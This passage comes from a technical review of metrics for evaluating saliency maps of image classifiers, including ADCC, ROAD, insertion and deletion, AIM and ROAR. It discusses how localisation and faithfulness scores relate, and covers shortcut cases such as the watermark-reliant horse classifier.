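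*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) shows a way around the penalty with HalfCAM, a map that has the value 0.5 at every pixel except two, one of which is 0 and the other 1. Used as a mask, it only dims the picture. If dimming does not lower the classifier's confidence, HalfCAM's ADCC is $3/(1+2+1)=0.75$, almost the same as Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods. Despite this weakness, *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on producing sharper image features, uses ADCC to combine its measures of map quality.

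Domeniconi and colleagues replace average drop in the formula with ROAD (remove and debias), an earlier test that compares two orders of removal. For shares $k$ of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, it removes either the least or the most relevant pixels first and averages the difference in class probability:

$$\mathrm{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(f_c\big(x^{\text{least}}_k\big)-f_c\big(x^{\text{most}}_k\big)\Big).$$

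ROAD fills removed pixels by blending them with their surroundings and adding a little noise. A nearly flat map gives no useful order for removing pixels, so the difference and the new combined score, ARCC, are both close to zero. The fake maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

They also checked the measures on generated pictures in which a coloured shape determines the class and the background is uninformative. Average drop correlated least with the known answers, and ARCC correlated most. But those answers mark every pixel of the shape, which assumes that a map should cover the whole object, and a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ARCC penalises background, but weaker evidence that it can show whether a map should cover all of an object.

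### Fuller maps with worse scores

In *LICO*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2023) report the opposite bias. They trained image classifiers to align their features with those of a text model, partly because they thought ordinary class labels lead to maps that cover only part of an object. In an appendix headed "More comprehensive locations yield lower metrics", they show photographs with several target objects. Their network's maps cover the objects more fully than the ordinary network's, but score worse, with lower insertion and higher deletion scores. They call this "paradoxical to human cognition" and suspect that their fixed text model is better suited to pictures with a single object.

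Insertion reveals the highest-scoring parts of an image first. In an image of three birds, if a map spreads its highest scores over all three, the test at first reveals only a little of each. If the map concentrates on one bird, the test soon reveals enough of that bird to identify it. When one bird is sufficient, the concentrated map scores better because it leaves out the other two.

The deletion scores are also a problem because the two sets of maps explain different networks. The best possible deletion score is 0.05 for the invented classifier that needs both head and tail, and 0.10 for the one that can use either one alone. A network that can use more of the object keeps its answer longer as pixels are removed, so even a perfect map of it may score worse.

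These examples were selected failures, and the average results are different. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, LICO training raised insertion from 53.5 to 57.1 but also raised deletion from 13.3 to 15.1. Insertion minus deletion improved for all five saliency methods that had both baseline scores. So fuller maps can do worse on these tests, but the results don't show that they generally will.

Other work suggests that the direction of the bias varies. *Abs-CAM* (2022) attributes its method's low deletion score partly to more concentrated saliency regions. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, tested maps that explain segmentation networks and found that broader maps tended to score better on insertion. A method that pools gradients as Grad-CAM does had the best insertion score, while one that masks grid squares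 one at a time did best on deletion. They removed or inserted only the top 20 per cent of pixels inside the target object, so covering the background couldn't lower a broad map's score. They decided not to rank methods by insertion alone.

### Images unlike the training data

All these tests rely on the assumption that the score falls because the classifier has lost evidence. It might fall instead because a photograph with parts blacked out is unlike any image the classifier was trained on. Sicre lists this problem as a weakness of deletion and insertion, and adds that both tests are "biased towards sparse saliency maps".

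In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) show how large the effect can be. They removed the most relevant pixels in steps, up to half of the image, by setting them to zero, interpolating them from their neighbours as in ROAD, or applying their own adversarial method. The table gives the accuracy lost, averaged over the steps, as a share of the loss from replacing every pixel. The figures are averages over three image datasets and three convolutional networks.

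| Order of removal | Zero | Interpolation | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.751 | 0.788 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |

When removed pixels were replaced with zero, removing random pixels did as much damage as removing the ones Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random removal speckles the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's order cuts out a compact patch and leaves the rest intact. Integrated gradients, whose maps are fine-grained, did best with zero replacement but worse than Grad-CAM with the other two replacements. Scattered pixels clearly scored well here because removing them disrupts the image, so a low deletion score with black pixels is not evidence that a correct explanation is small.

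As a remedy, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019, which retrains the classifier on images with the pixels already removed. If accuracy stays low after retraining, unfamiliar holes can't be the reason, because the new network was trained on images with holes. The removed pixels must have contained information that the network could not get from the remaining ones.

Retraining introduces other errors. Hsieh and colleagues note that the shape of the holes can reveal the class, as the positions of the selected pixels may have done in Carter and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy then stays high even though the map marked the right pixels.

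ROAR can also count against a correct map of one network when evidence is redundant. Suppose the original network uses only the head, and a faithful map marks only the head. After the head is removed, a new network can learn to use the tail, so accuracy recovers and the map fails. A map that marks both the head and the tail passes, although the original network did not use the tail. ROAR therefore favors maps of all the useful information in the dataset, which is close to what Żołna and colleagues wanted for doctors.

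Hsieh and colleagues designed adversarial information masking (AIM) to avoid both blank pixels and retraining. AIM first makes an adversarial copy of the image by changing the pixel values ten times in the direction that increases the classifier's error, within a limit on the total change. They set this limit so that the classifier does no better than chance on the complete copies. The test then replaces selected pixels of the original with the corresponding pixels of the copy.

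They use two checks to judge a way of replacing pixels, one of which is that a random map should do equally well whether the test starts with its highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels. On images, the gap between the two orders was 0.000 for AIM, −0.001 for zeroing and 0.022 for interpolation. AIM's advantage over zeroing on this check therefore came from other data, mainly recordings of brain activity.

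The second check is whether the two orders rank the saliency methods alike. If a method finds the important pixels, removing its top pixels should cause a large loss and removing its bottom ones a small loss. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings, including 5 of the 9 for images. On ImageNet, however, interpolation was the most consistent with all three networks, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. Zeroing had correlations of −0.62 to −0.31, so methods that ranked well in one order tended to rank poorly in the other.

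AIM makes a good case against zeroing, but its case for using adversarial changes instead is mixed. Adversarial changes exploit a network's weak points, so a small change to a pixel can harm the prediction even if the pixel's original content did not support the label. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test transformer-based networks or generated data with known relevant features. Such data would be the obvious way to check whether the harmful changes fall on pixels that supported the label.

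Their results also bear on the dispute that began with *Grad-CAM++*. The extra coverage of Grad-CAM++ maps made no detectable difference under AIM. The gap between the two orders of removal was 0.533 for Grad-CAM and 0.531 for Grad-CAM++, with standard deviations of about 0.1 across datasets and networks.

### Whether the tests agree

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrowed a way of checking such measures from psychological testing. A measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, but an unreliable measure can't be valid. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods, and computed Krippendorff's alpha,

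$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random.

The measures they tested use mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the target class, and don't remove any pixels. One measure is the share of a map's positive score that falls on those two photographs. With ResNet-50, alpha for this share was 0.88 when the photographs showed cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet. With VGG11, a smaller network, it never reached 0.6. Rankings of saliency methods can therefore be fairly stable for a given measure, network and dataset, but different measures usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them.

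Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with a single bright pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score. Average drop has the opposite fault, because a map that covers the whole image gets a perfect score. Both measures could be highly reliable and still be useless for deciding how large a map should be.

Published deletion and insertion scores conflict even on a simple comparison. Three groups tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which highlights more of the object, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The third row gives the scores of the ordinary network, before LICO training.

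| Source | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM++ | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues | 17.5 | 14.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| Sicre | 14.7 | 14.7 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 13.3 | 14.8 | 53.5 | 50.0 |

The fuller maps score better on both tests in the first row, about the same in the second and worse on both in the third. The groups may have used different images, replacement colours, step sizes or trained weights. Whatever the cause, it affects the scores more than the choice between the two methods does, so none of these results is good evidence that fuller maps are better or worse. Average drop is no more consistent between groups. Poppi and colleagues measured 33.0 per cent for Grad-CAM, while Sicre measured 12.2 per cent.

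Researchers can also design a method to score well on a particular measure. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that automatically generates a CAM formula optimised for any chosen measure. Opti-CAM similarly does well on average drop and gain because it searches for the mask that most raises the class score. As with LAX, a high score on the measure a method was built for is not independent evidence that its maps are good explanations.

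### Choosing a size

Combined scores that penalise size do not settle how large a map should be, because the result depends on how much weight the penalty gets. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ maps were about twice as bright overall as Grad-CAM maps (a complexity of 44.0 per cent against 22.2), and the classifier lost less confidence with them. Poppi and colleagues weighted all three components equally and obtained almost the same ADCC for both, 75.9 for Grad-CAM++ and 75.3 for Grad-CAM. Counting complexity twice in the harmonic mean changes these scores to 69.7 and 75.9, which clearly favours the smaller Grad-CAM maps, while counting average drop twice changes them to 78.4 and 73.0, which clearly favours the fuller Grad-CAM++ maps. Nothing in the classifier's behaviour determines which weighting is correct. Even with equal weights, Grad-CAM++ scored higher on three of their six networks and lower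 on the other three.

Removal tests can still answer narrower questions about a particular map. They can show that a region is sufficient in practice, if the result holds for several kinds of replacement, and whether the classifier has other evidence that the map omits. For the bird whose head and tail are each sufficient, the tests justify a map of the head but also show that it omits the tail. The better explanation then depends on whether the user wants one sufficient reason or all of them.

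## Whether localisation scores track faithfulness

The dispute over coverage would matter less if localisation tests and removal tests ranked saliency methods in the same order, because researchers could then grade maps against object outlines and expect the best-scoring method to be faithful too. But the rankings may differ. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method that pushes its scores onto the foreground will do better at localisation whatever the model does. The rankings could still agree if classifiers mostly use the object and poor maps mostly go wrong by marking the background. Several groups have scored the same maps both ways, so the rankings can be compared.

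### Opti-CAM

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, concluded from such a comparison that localisation and interpretability are "not necessarily aligned". Their method, like Grad-CAM, draws a map as a weighted sum of the network's feature maps $A^k$. Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients, but Opti-CAM searches for new weights for every image. It has one adjustable number $u_k$ per feature map:

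$$S(u)=\sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k\,A^k,\qquad u^*=\arg\max_u f_c\big(x\odot n(\mathrm{up}(S(u)))\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{up}$ enlarges the map to the size of the image $x$, $n$ rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its value in the map. Opti-CAM searches for the mixture of feature maps that gives the darkened image the highest score $f_c$ for the class. Methods that optimise a free mask need extra terms to keep it smooth, but Opti-CAM doesn't, because it can only mix patterns that the network has already computed. The search is slow. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) reports that it took 16 seconds on a vision transformer, compared with 0.14 seconds for Grad-CAM.

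The formula does not penalise large maps. The toy network with a head detector and a feather detector shows this, assuming that darkening a square reduces both detectors' values there in proportion. When all the weight is on the feather detector, the map is 1 on all 40 squares of the bird, and the masked image keeps its full class score of 50. The Grad-CAM map, scaled to a peak of 1, is only 0.08 on the body and tail, so the masked image keeps about 34 points. Opti-CAM would therefore choose the flat map of the whole bird, even though that map does not show that the five head squares supply 65 per cent of the score.

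The table gives Sicre's scores for ResNet-50. "Extremal perturbations" is the fixed-area mask of Fong and colleagues.

| Method | Average drop (low is good) | Insertion (high) | Deletion (low) | Pointing game (high) | Box accuracy (high) | Relevance mass (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 62.0 | 19.7 | 59.4 | 49.2 | 30.5 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 65.7 | 16.3 | 68.7 | 54.5 | 32.4 |
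| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 66.3 | 14.7 | 69.8 | 56.2 | 33.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.9 | 66.0 | 14.7 | 69.9 | 56.2 | 33.1 |
| Layer-CAM | 15.6 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 33.0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 38.1 | 70.7 | 15.0 | 64.8 | 44.2 | 38.2 |

Opti-CAM has by far the lowest average drop, but the peak of its map falls on the object about ten points less often than Grad-CAM's, and its box accuracy is seven points lower. If average drop measured faithfulness, the most faithful maps here would be among the worst at locating objects.

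But a low average drop is close to what Opti-CAM optimises, as Sicre acknowledges. It does not optimise insertion or deletion, and it comes last of the six on both. Sicre objects that those two tests use unfamiliar images and favour sparse maps. This weakens the evidence against Opti-CAM but isn't independent evidence that its maps are more faithful. On VGG16, however, Opti-CAM's deletion score was slightly better than Grad-CAM's (11.0 against 11.6), though its insertion score was still worse (59.2 against 64.1).

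The localisation results are mixed too. On box error, which uses a different rule for drawing the box, Opti-CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, with an error of 64.8 per cent against 65.8. Extremal perturbations show almost the opposite pattern to Opti-CAM, with the best insertion and relevance mass but the worst average drop and box accuracy. The table could therefore be used to argue either that localisation and faithfulness agree or that they conflict, depending on which measure of each is chosen.

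On vision transformers, Opti-CAM's maps seem to cover almost everything. For ViT-B, Torres Figueroa reports a relevance mass of 28.7 for Opti-CAM and 28.6 for Fake-CAM, a nearly uniform map that leaves out only one corner of the image, so Opti-CAM's saliency was hardly more concentrated on the object. Their box accuracies were also close, at 48.0 and 47.9. But masking with Opti-CAM raised the class probability in 90.1 per cent of images, compared with 48.3 per cent for Fake-CAM.

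Torres Figueroa and Sicre also give different formulas for average gain. Torres Figueroa divides the rise in probability by $1-y$, while Sicre divides it by $y$. Their scores for ViT-B are identical, so one formula must be wrong. If it is Sicre's, Opti-CAM's gain of 68.8 on ResNet-50 means that masking raised the classifier's probability, on average, by more than two thirds of the difference between its original value and 1.

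### The annotated box as a map

Sicre reports a more direct test, which uses the human-drawn box around the object as a saliency map. The average drop in the classifier's confidence was 67.2 per cent with only the inside of the box visible, but 44.0 per cent with only the background outside it visible.

Each method's map can also be cut in two at the edge of the box. These are the average drops, in per cent.

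| Map | Complete | Part inside the box | Part outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box or background | – | 67.2 | 44.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 72.6 | 52.1 |
| Score-CAM | 12.5 | 71.5 | 50.5 |
| Layer-CAM | 49.2 | 84.2 | 74.4 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.4 | 62.5 | 34.8 |

Sicre does not name the photographs or the network for this test. The network was probably VGG16, because Layer-CAM's average drop was 49.2 in this test, compared with 48.9 on VGG16 and 15.6 on ResNet-50. The box results therefore shouldn't be combined with the ResNet-50 scores above. Opti-CAM masks an image by multiplying it by the map, so the hidden area is presumably set to zero.

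The result doesn't prove that the classifier relies more on the background than on the object. One simpler explanation is that the two halves of the test hide different amounts of the picture. On ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal found that a box around the whole image was wrong 59.7 per cent of the time, so the object's box fills less than half the frame in roughly 60 per cent of photographs. If Sicre's photographs were similar, keeping only the box usually blacked out more of the picture than removing it did.

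The area treated as background may also contain another instance of the object. *Self-taught Object Localization with Deep Networks* (2014) shows a photograph of two dogs in which hiding one barely lowers the class score, because the network can still recognise the other. In other examples from the paper, the surroundings are enough to keep the score high. Such context is real evidence for the class, but the second dog should be counted as object rather than background.

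Cropping gives very different results from blacking out. On Dabkowski and Gal's measure for enlarged crops, the human-drawn boxes scored much better than the whole image and also better than a box in the centre (0.284 against 0.645; lower is better). That measure rewards small crops as well as confident answers, so the result doesn't prove that the classifier kept all its confidence. Still, it would be surprising if the object alone were poor evidence. The black surroundings, rather than the missing background, may have caused much of the 67.2 per cent drop.

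With the object hidden, the part of the Opti-CAM map outside the box raised the class probability above that of the complete photograph in 47.1 per cent of images. Showing the entire background did so in only 16.3 per cent. Part of the difference could arise because the map may select useful context and second objects while hiding distractions. But an optimised pattern of dimming can also push a classifier towards a label by itself, and the search chose this pattern because it raised the class score. Fong and Vedaldi showed a similar effect in the opposite direction, where swirls on the rim of a cup pushed a classifier away from "cup".

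In this test, a saliency method that reproduced the human-drawn box exactly would have an average drop of 67.2 per cent, which is worse than the complete map of any real method in Sicre's comparison. Average drop and localisation would therefore conflict even if a method found every object. Finding out whether the classifier is responsible would require repeating the test with rectangles of the same size elsewhere in the picture, and with blur instead of black.

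### Training for consistent maps

A developer can also improve localisation by changing how the classifier is trained. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an improvement comes with better faithfulness scores in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They studied Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), an existing training method that rewards a network when its Grad-CAM maps follow changes to the image. For example, if the map of a scan marks a spot on the left, the map of the mirrored scan should mark the same spot on the right.

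Write $g(x)$ for the Grad-CAM map of image $x$ and $T_i$ for the random crop or flip applied to image $x_i$. For a batch of $n$ images, CGC adds the following loss for each image:

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

The similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine between two maps, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar maps from dissimilar ones. The loss is small when the transformed map of an image resembles the map of the transformed image more than the maps of other images in the batch. The loss uses no outlines, so it does not directly teach the network where the tumour is. It also doesn't require faithful maps, because a network could consistently highlight the same irrelevant mark.

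Akter and colleagues used 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice shows one of three tumour types, with the tumour outlined by radiologists. They divided the slices into five groups, keeping each patient's slices together. For each test group, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on the other four groups, one in the ordinary way and one with CGC. The table shows averages over the five test groups. Region removal cuts each image into 70 small areas and removes them in order of average saliency.

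| Score | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose. In the removal tests, insertion improved, deletion worsened and region removal stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation doesn't justify claiming greater faithfulness, and that researchers should report each property under its own name.

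The results support that modest conclusion, but they do not show that faithfulness fell or even that the removal tests really disagree. Insertion and deletion scores each changed by 0.05, less than the standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07 between the five groups. The pointing game score rose by nearly nine points, more than the variation of about four points between groups. Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed, so they cannot say how much the results would change if they retrained the same networks.

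The two columns describe different classifiers, as in the comparison of LICO with ordinary training, so a worse deletion score does not necessarily mean a less accurate map. CGC could have changed what the network used, how well Grad-CAM described it, or both. Akter and colleagues assessed the consistency that CGC is meant to improve only by looking at examples.

The results for separate tumour types show that a removal score may depend very little on the map. Under ordinary training, the maps for pituitary tumours localised them very poorly, with a pointing score of 7.1 per cent and a relevance mass of 3.2 per cent. Yet those maps had the best deletion and region-removal scores of the three types, 0.07 and 0.91, and the worst insertion score, 0.43. Meningiomas had the best insertion score, 0.96, and the worst deletion score, 0.69.

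All of these figures could arise if the network tends to predict "meningioma" when much of a scan is missing. The probability of meningioma would then stay high and that of a pituitary tumour would collapse, whichever parts of the scan the test hides. Both scores would reflect the network's default prediction more than the quality of the map. Akter and colleagues do not test this, but they could by giving the network a blank scan.

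Default answers matter most when a classifier has few classes, since it must assign one of them even to a meaningless picture. *Few-class Fidelity* (Marchadour, Soto Vega and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this situation, which replaces parts of the image with perturbations that resemble the training data and make the classifier uncertain. The paper compares this measure with localisation and segmentation scores on photographs of vehicles and on medical CT scans. It concludes that the domain, the data preparation and the explanation method jointly affect the outcome, which is a reason not to apply results from photographs to scans. The conclusion doesn't cover how closely the new measure agrees with the localisation and segmentation scores.

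In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, most of the methods that explain a particular class highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their faithfulness scores differed substantially. Highlighting the lesion was therefore not enough to predict a method's faithfulness score. The ranking of the methods also depended on how the test replaced the hidden parts of the scan. Some of the advantage of class-specific methods disappeared when the researchers compared versions that did not use the class.

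### Gains on both standards

Sometimes one change improves both localisation and faithfulness scores. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines Grad-CAM maps from all of a network's convolutional layers instead of only the last. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and late layers to larger patterns such as body parts. The method gives each layer an importance score based on its Grad-CAM weights, limits extreme scores (Winsorization) so that a few layers cannot dominate, and adds the enlarged maps in proportion to the adjusted scores. A percentile $p$, which the user can change, sets the limit. Low values bring out fine detail, and high values give broader maps.

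The following scores are for DenseNet121, a convolutional network, on part of Pascal VOC. The second row is the distance between the centre of the map and the centre of the human-drawn outline.

| Score | Grad-CAM | Winsor-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| IoU (high is good) | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| Distance between centres (low) | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Insertion (high) | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| Deletion (low) | 0.242 | 0.197 |

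Both methods explain the same trained network, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the CGC experiment. But it favours Winsor-CAM in a different way, because Wall and colleagues chose the value of $p$ that scored best on each image, while Grad-CAM had nothing to adjust. They present the result as the upper limit of what a user could reach by tuning the map. A real user would not have the object's outline, so they could not tell which value gives the highest IoU.

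Choosing the setting separately for each measure also makes it uncertain whether any single map improved on both. Suppose one setting gives an image an IoU of 0.5 and a deletion score of 0.3, and another gives 0.3 and 0.2, where a lower deletion score is better. The reported scores would then be 0.5 and 0.2, although no map achieves both. With one fixed setting for all images, even the worst version of Winsor-CAM beat FullGrad, another method that combines layers, on every measure. That result is fairer, but it does not compare Winsor-CAM with Grad-CAM.

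Kim and colleagues likewise reported that CALM improved both attribution and localisation. However, their best results on the two tasks came from networks trained in different ways and, for bird images, from maps for different sets of classes.

Localisation and faithfulness scores should sometimes rise together, because removing irrelevant background from a map can improve both. For example, a map for the invented classifier that recognises the bird from either its head or its tail might mark the head, the tail and 20 squares of sky. Removing the sky raises the map's relevance mass from 33 to 100 per cent and its pixel IoU with the bird from 0.17 to 0.25. It also improves the insertion score. If all marked squares have the same value, the original map can score as low as 0.75 because the test might reveal the sky first, whereas the map of only the head and tail always scores 0.95.

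Extending the clean map over the body, which the classifier ignores, leaves relevance mass at 100 per cent and raises IoU from 0.25 to 1, but insertion can fall to 0.65 because the test may reveal the body first. Localisation and faithfulness scores therefore agree about errors in the background but disagree about parts of the object that the classifier doesn't use. They would also disagree if the classifier used the sky, because leaving the sky out of the map would improve localisation but omit real evidence.

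Whether localisation and faithfulness scores agree therefore depends on how the maps a study compares differ. The scores should agree when the study compares noisy and clean maps of a network that uses the object, but they may not when it compares narrow and broad maps of the same network.

### Correlations across methods

Neither Sicre nor Akter and colleagues report a correlation between localisation and faithfulness across saliency methods, but Sicre's ResNet-50 scores allow a rough calculation. The table below gives Spearman's rank correlation for the six methods listed earlier. This correlation is 1 when two measures put the methods in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. The signs are set so that a positive value means methods that do better on one measure tend to do better on the other.

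| | Pointing game | Relevance mass | Box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | −0.43 | −0.77 | 0.06 |
| Insertion | 0.37 | 0.83 | −0.06 |
| Deletion | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Six methods are too few for precise estimates. A correlation must exceed about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only one of the nine does. Four of the six methods also have pointing scores within 1.3 points of one another, so small changes could reorder them. The table does show that "faithfulness" has no single relation to localisation, even within one set of maps, since methods with good pointing scores tend to do well on deletion and badly on average drop.

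The test photographs may make localisation scores hard to tell apart. *Score-CAM* (2019) notes that objects in the ILSVRC validation images often fill most of the frame and that such images are unsuitable for testing localisation. Almost any peak near the middle of such an image would count as a hit.

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, using 11 saliency methods, ImageNet, ten collections of medical images and three models (a convolutional network, a vision transformer and CLIP's image encoder). They report that faithfulness, localisation and robustness "do not align in how they rate methods". To score localisation, however, they start from a blurred image, restore the regions that the map ranks highest and record how the classifier's output recovers as the amount of information in the picture grows.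 They don't compare the map with object outlines or boxes. One version of the score, the performance information curve (PIC), tracks the classifier's confidence, and the other, AIC, tracks whether its answer is correct. Both are closely related to insertion, so the benchmark cannot show whether overlap with objects tracks faithfulness.

In Kowsar and colleagues' results, removal tests can rank the same method very differently. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods, 0.630, and the worst deletion score, 0.165. Guided integrated gradients, which adapts its path to the size of the gradients, had the best deletion score, 0.038, but an insertion score of only 0.279. Kowsar and colleagues describe how the measures relate without giving coefficients, but their scores for this network imply rank correlations of 0.68 between insertion and PIC, −0.38 between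 deletion and PIC, and −0.15 between insertion and deletion.

Some of the summaries in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* need care. In the supplement, the PIC and AIC columns are identical to three decimal places for every method on ImageNet, although they should measure different things. This looks like an error, and it counts the same numbers twice in the average ranks. Grad-CAM's average rank with ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in the main paper but 4.50 in the supplement, and the listed scores give 4.50. On one collection of blood-cell images, PIC ranged only from 0.497 to 0.501 across all 11 methods, which is too narrow to rank them.

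Other studies have calculated correlations between different pairs of measures. Stassin et al. (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared measures of faithfulness, robustness, complexity and sensitivity to randomised network weights, but not localisation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tested only whether faithfulness measures agree with each other from image to image. The correlation between scores from removing the most relevant pixels first and scores from removing the least relevant first ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the saliency method. Even when two tests differed only in the colour that replaced the removed pixels, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.77. A later survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), found that rankings by insertion, deletion and two other removal tests still did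 not usually agree.

The tools for a proper comparison exist. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), for example, provides software that scores maps both for alignment with human annotations and for faithfulness. But disagreement among the faithfulness measures limits what any such study could find. If two of them have a rank correlation of $\rho$, a localisation score that correlates equally with both can reach at most

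$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

In Kowsar and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, the correlation between insertion and deletion is $\rho = -0.15$, so a localisation score cannot have a correlation above 0.65 with both tests. It could exceed 0.65 with one, but only by matching the other less well.

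## Evidence outside the object and tests with known answers

Object outlines can stand in for a classifier's evidence only if the classifier uses the object. High accuracy does not prove that it does. Photographs of horses also contain riders, fences and grass, and a classifier trained only to match labels can use anything in the picture that predicts them.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but is not part of what the label names. Relying on shortcuts is also commonly called "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that the name comes from Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reacting to his questioners' facial expressions. He could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

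### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC photographs. One was a pretrained deep network that they fine-tuned on the photographs. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's small-scale patterns as a long list of numbers. Both had excellent test accuracy on classes such as horses, trains and cars.

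To see what each classifier relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the classifier's output $f(x)$ and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs at each step, until every pixel $p$ has a score $R_p$ and the scores add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x).$$

The deep network's map of a horse photograph highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from an automatic search of Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Neither the organisers of the Pascal VOC competition nor its entrants noticed the tags for many years.

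A map like this can only raise suspicion, because the map itself could be wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore edited the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but barely changed the deep network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the deep network also had a shortcut, for the label "aeroplane". They used spectral relevance analysis, which computes LRP maps for all the images of a class and groups similar maps for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector classifier and the label "horse", this produced four groups: one centred on a horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, in upright and in wide photographs. For the deep network and the label "aeroplane",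 one group centred on the borders of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. An earlier inspection by eye of the maps for all 20 classes had missed this.

So the premise that a good classifier uses the object can hold for one class and fail for another in the same network. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the difference, because the test photographs have the same tags and skies as the training photographs.

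### How overlap tests grade a shortcut

Suppose the invented bird photograph has a tag covering two background squares in one corner, and a classifier outputs "bird" if and only if it detects the tag. The table lists scores for three maps, each with a value of 1 on the squares it marks and 0 elsewhere.

| Map | Box IoU | PxAP | Pointing game | Relevance mass | Marks what the classifier used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
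| Tag only (2 squares) | 0 | 0.4 | miss | 0% | yes |
| Head only (5) | 0.125 | 0.475 | hit | 100% | no |
| Whole bird (40) | 1 | 1 | hit | 100% | no |

The only correct map ranks last on every test. A map of the whole bird and a map of just its head are both wrong here, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

Averages over a dataset can hide a shortcut. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, a faithful method might peak on the tag in those and on the horse in the rest. Its pointing score would be a respectable-looking 80 per cent, but a method that always peaked on the horse would score 100 per cent.

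A low overlap score doesn't prove that a classifier uses a shortcut either, because an inaccurate map of a classifier that doesn't use one can score just as badly. Editing the image can distinguish the two cases. For the classifier in the table, hiding the tag would change the answer, but hiding the bird would not.

### How much classifiers use backgrounds

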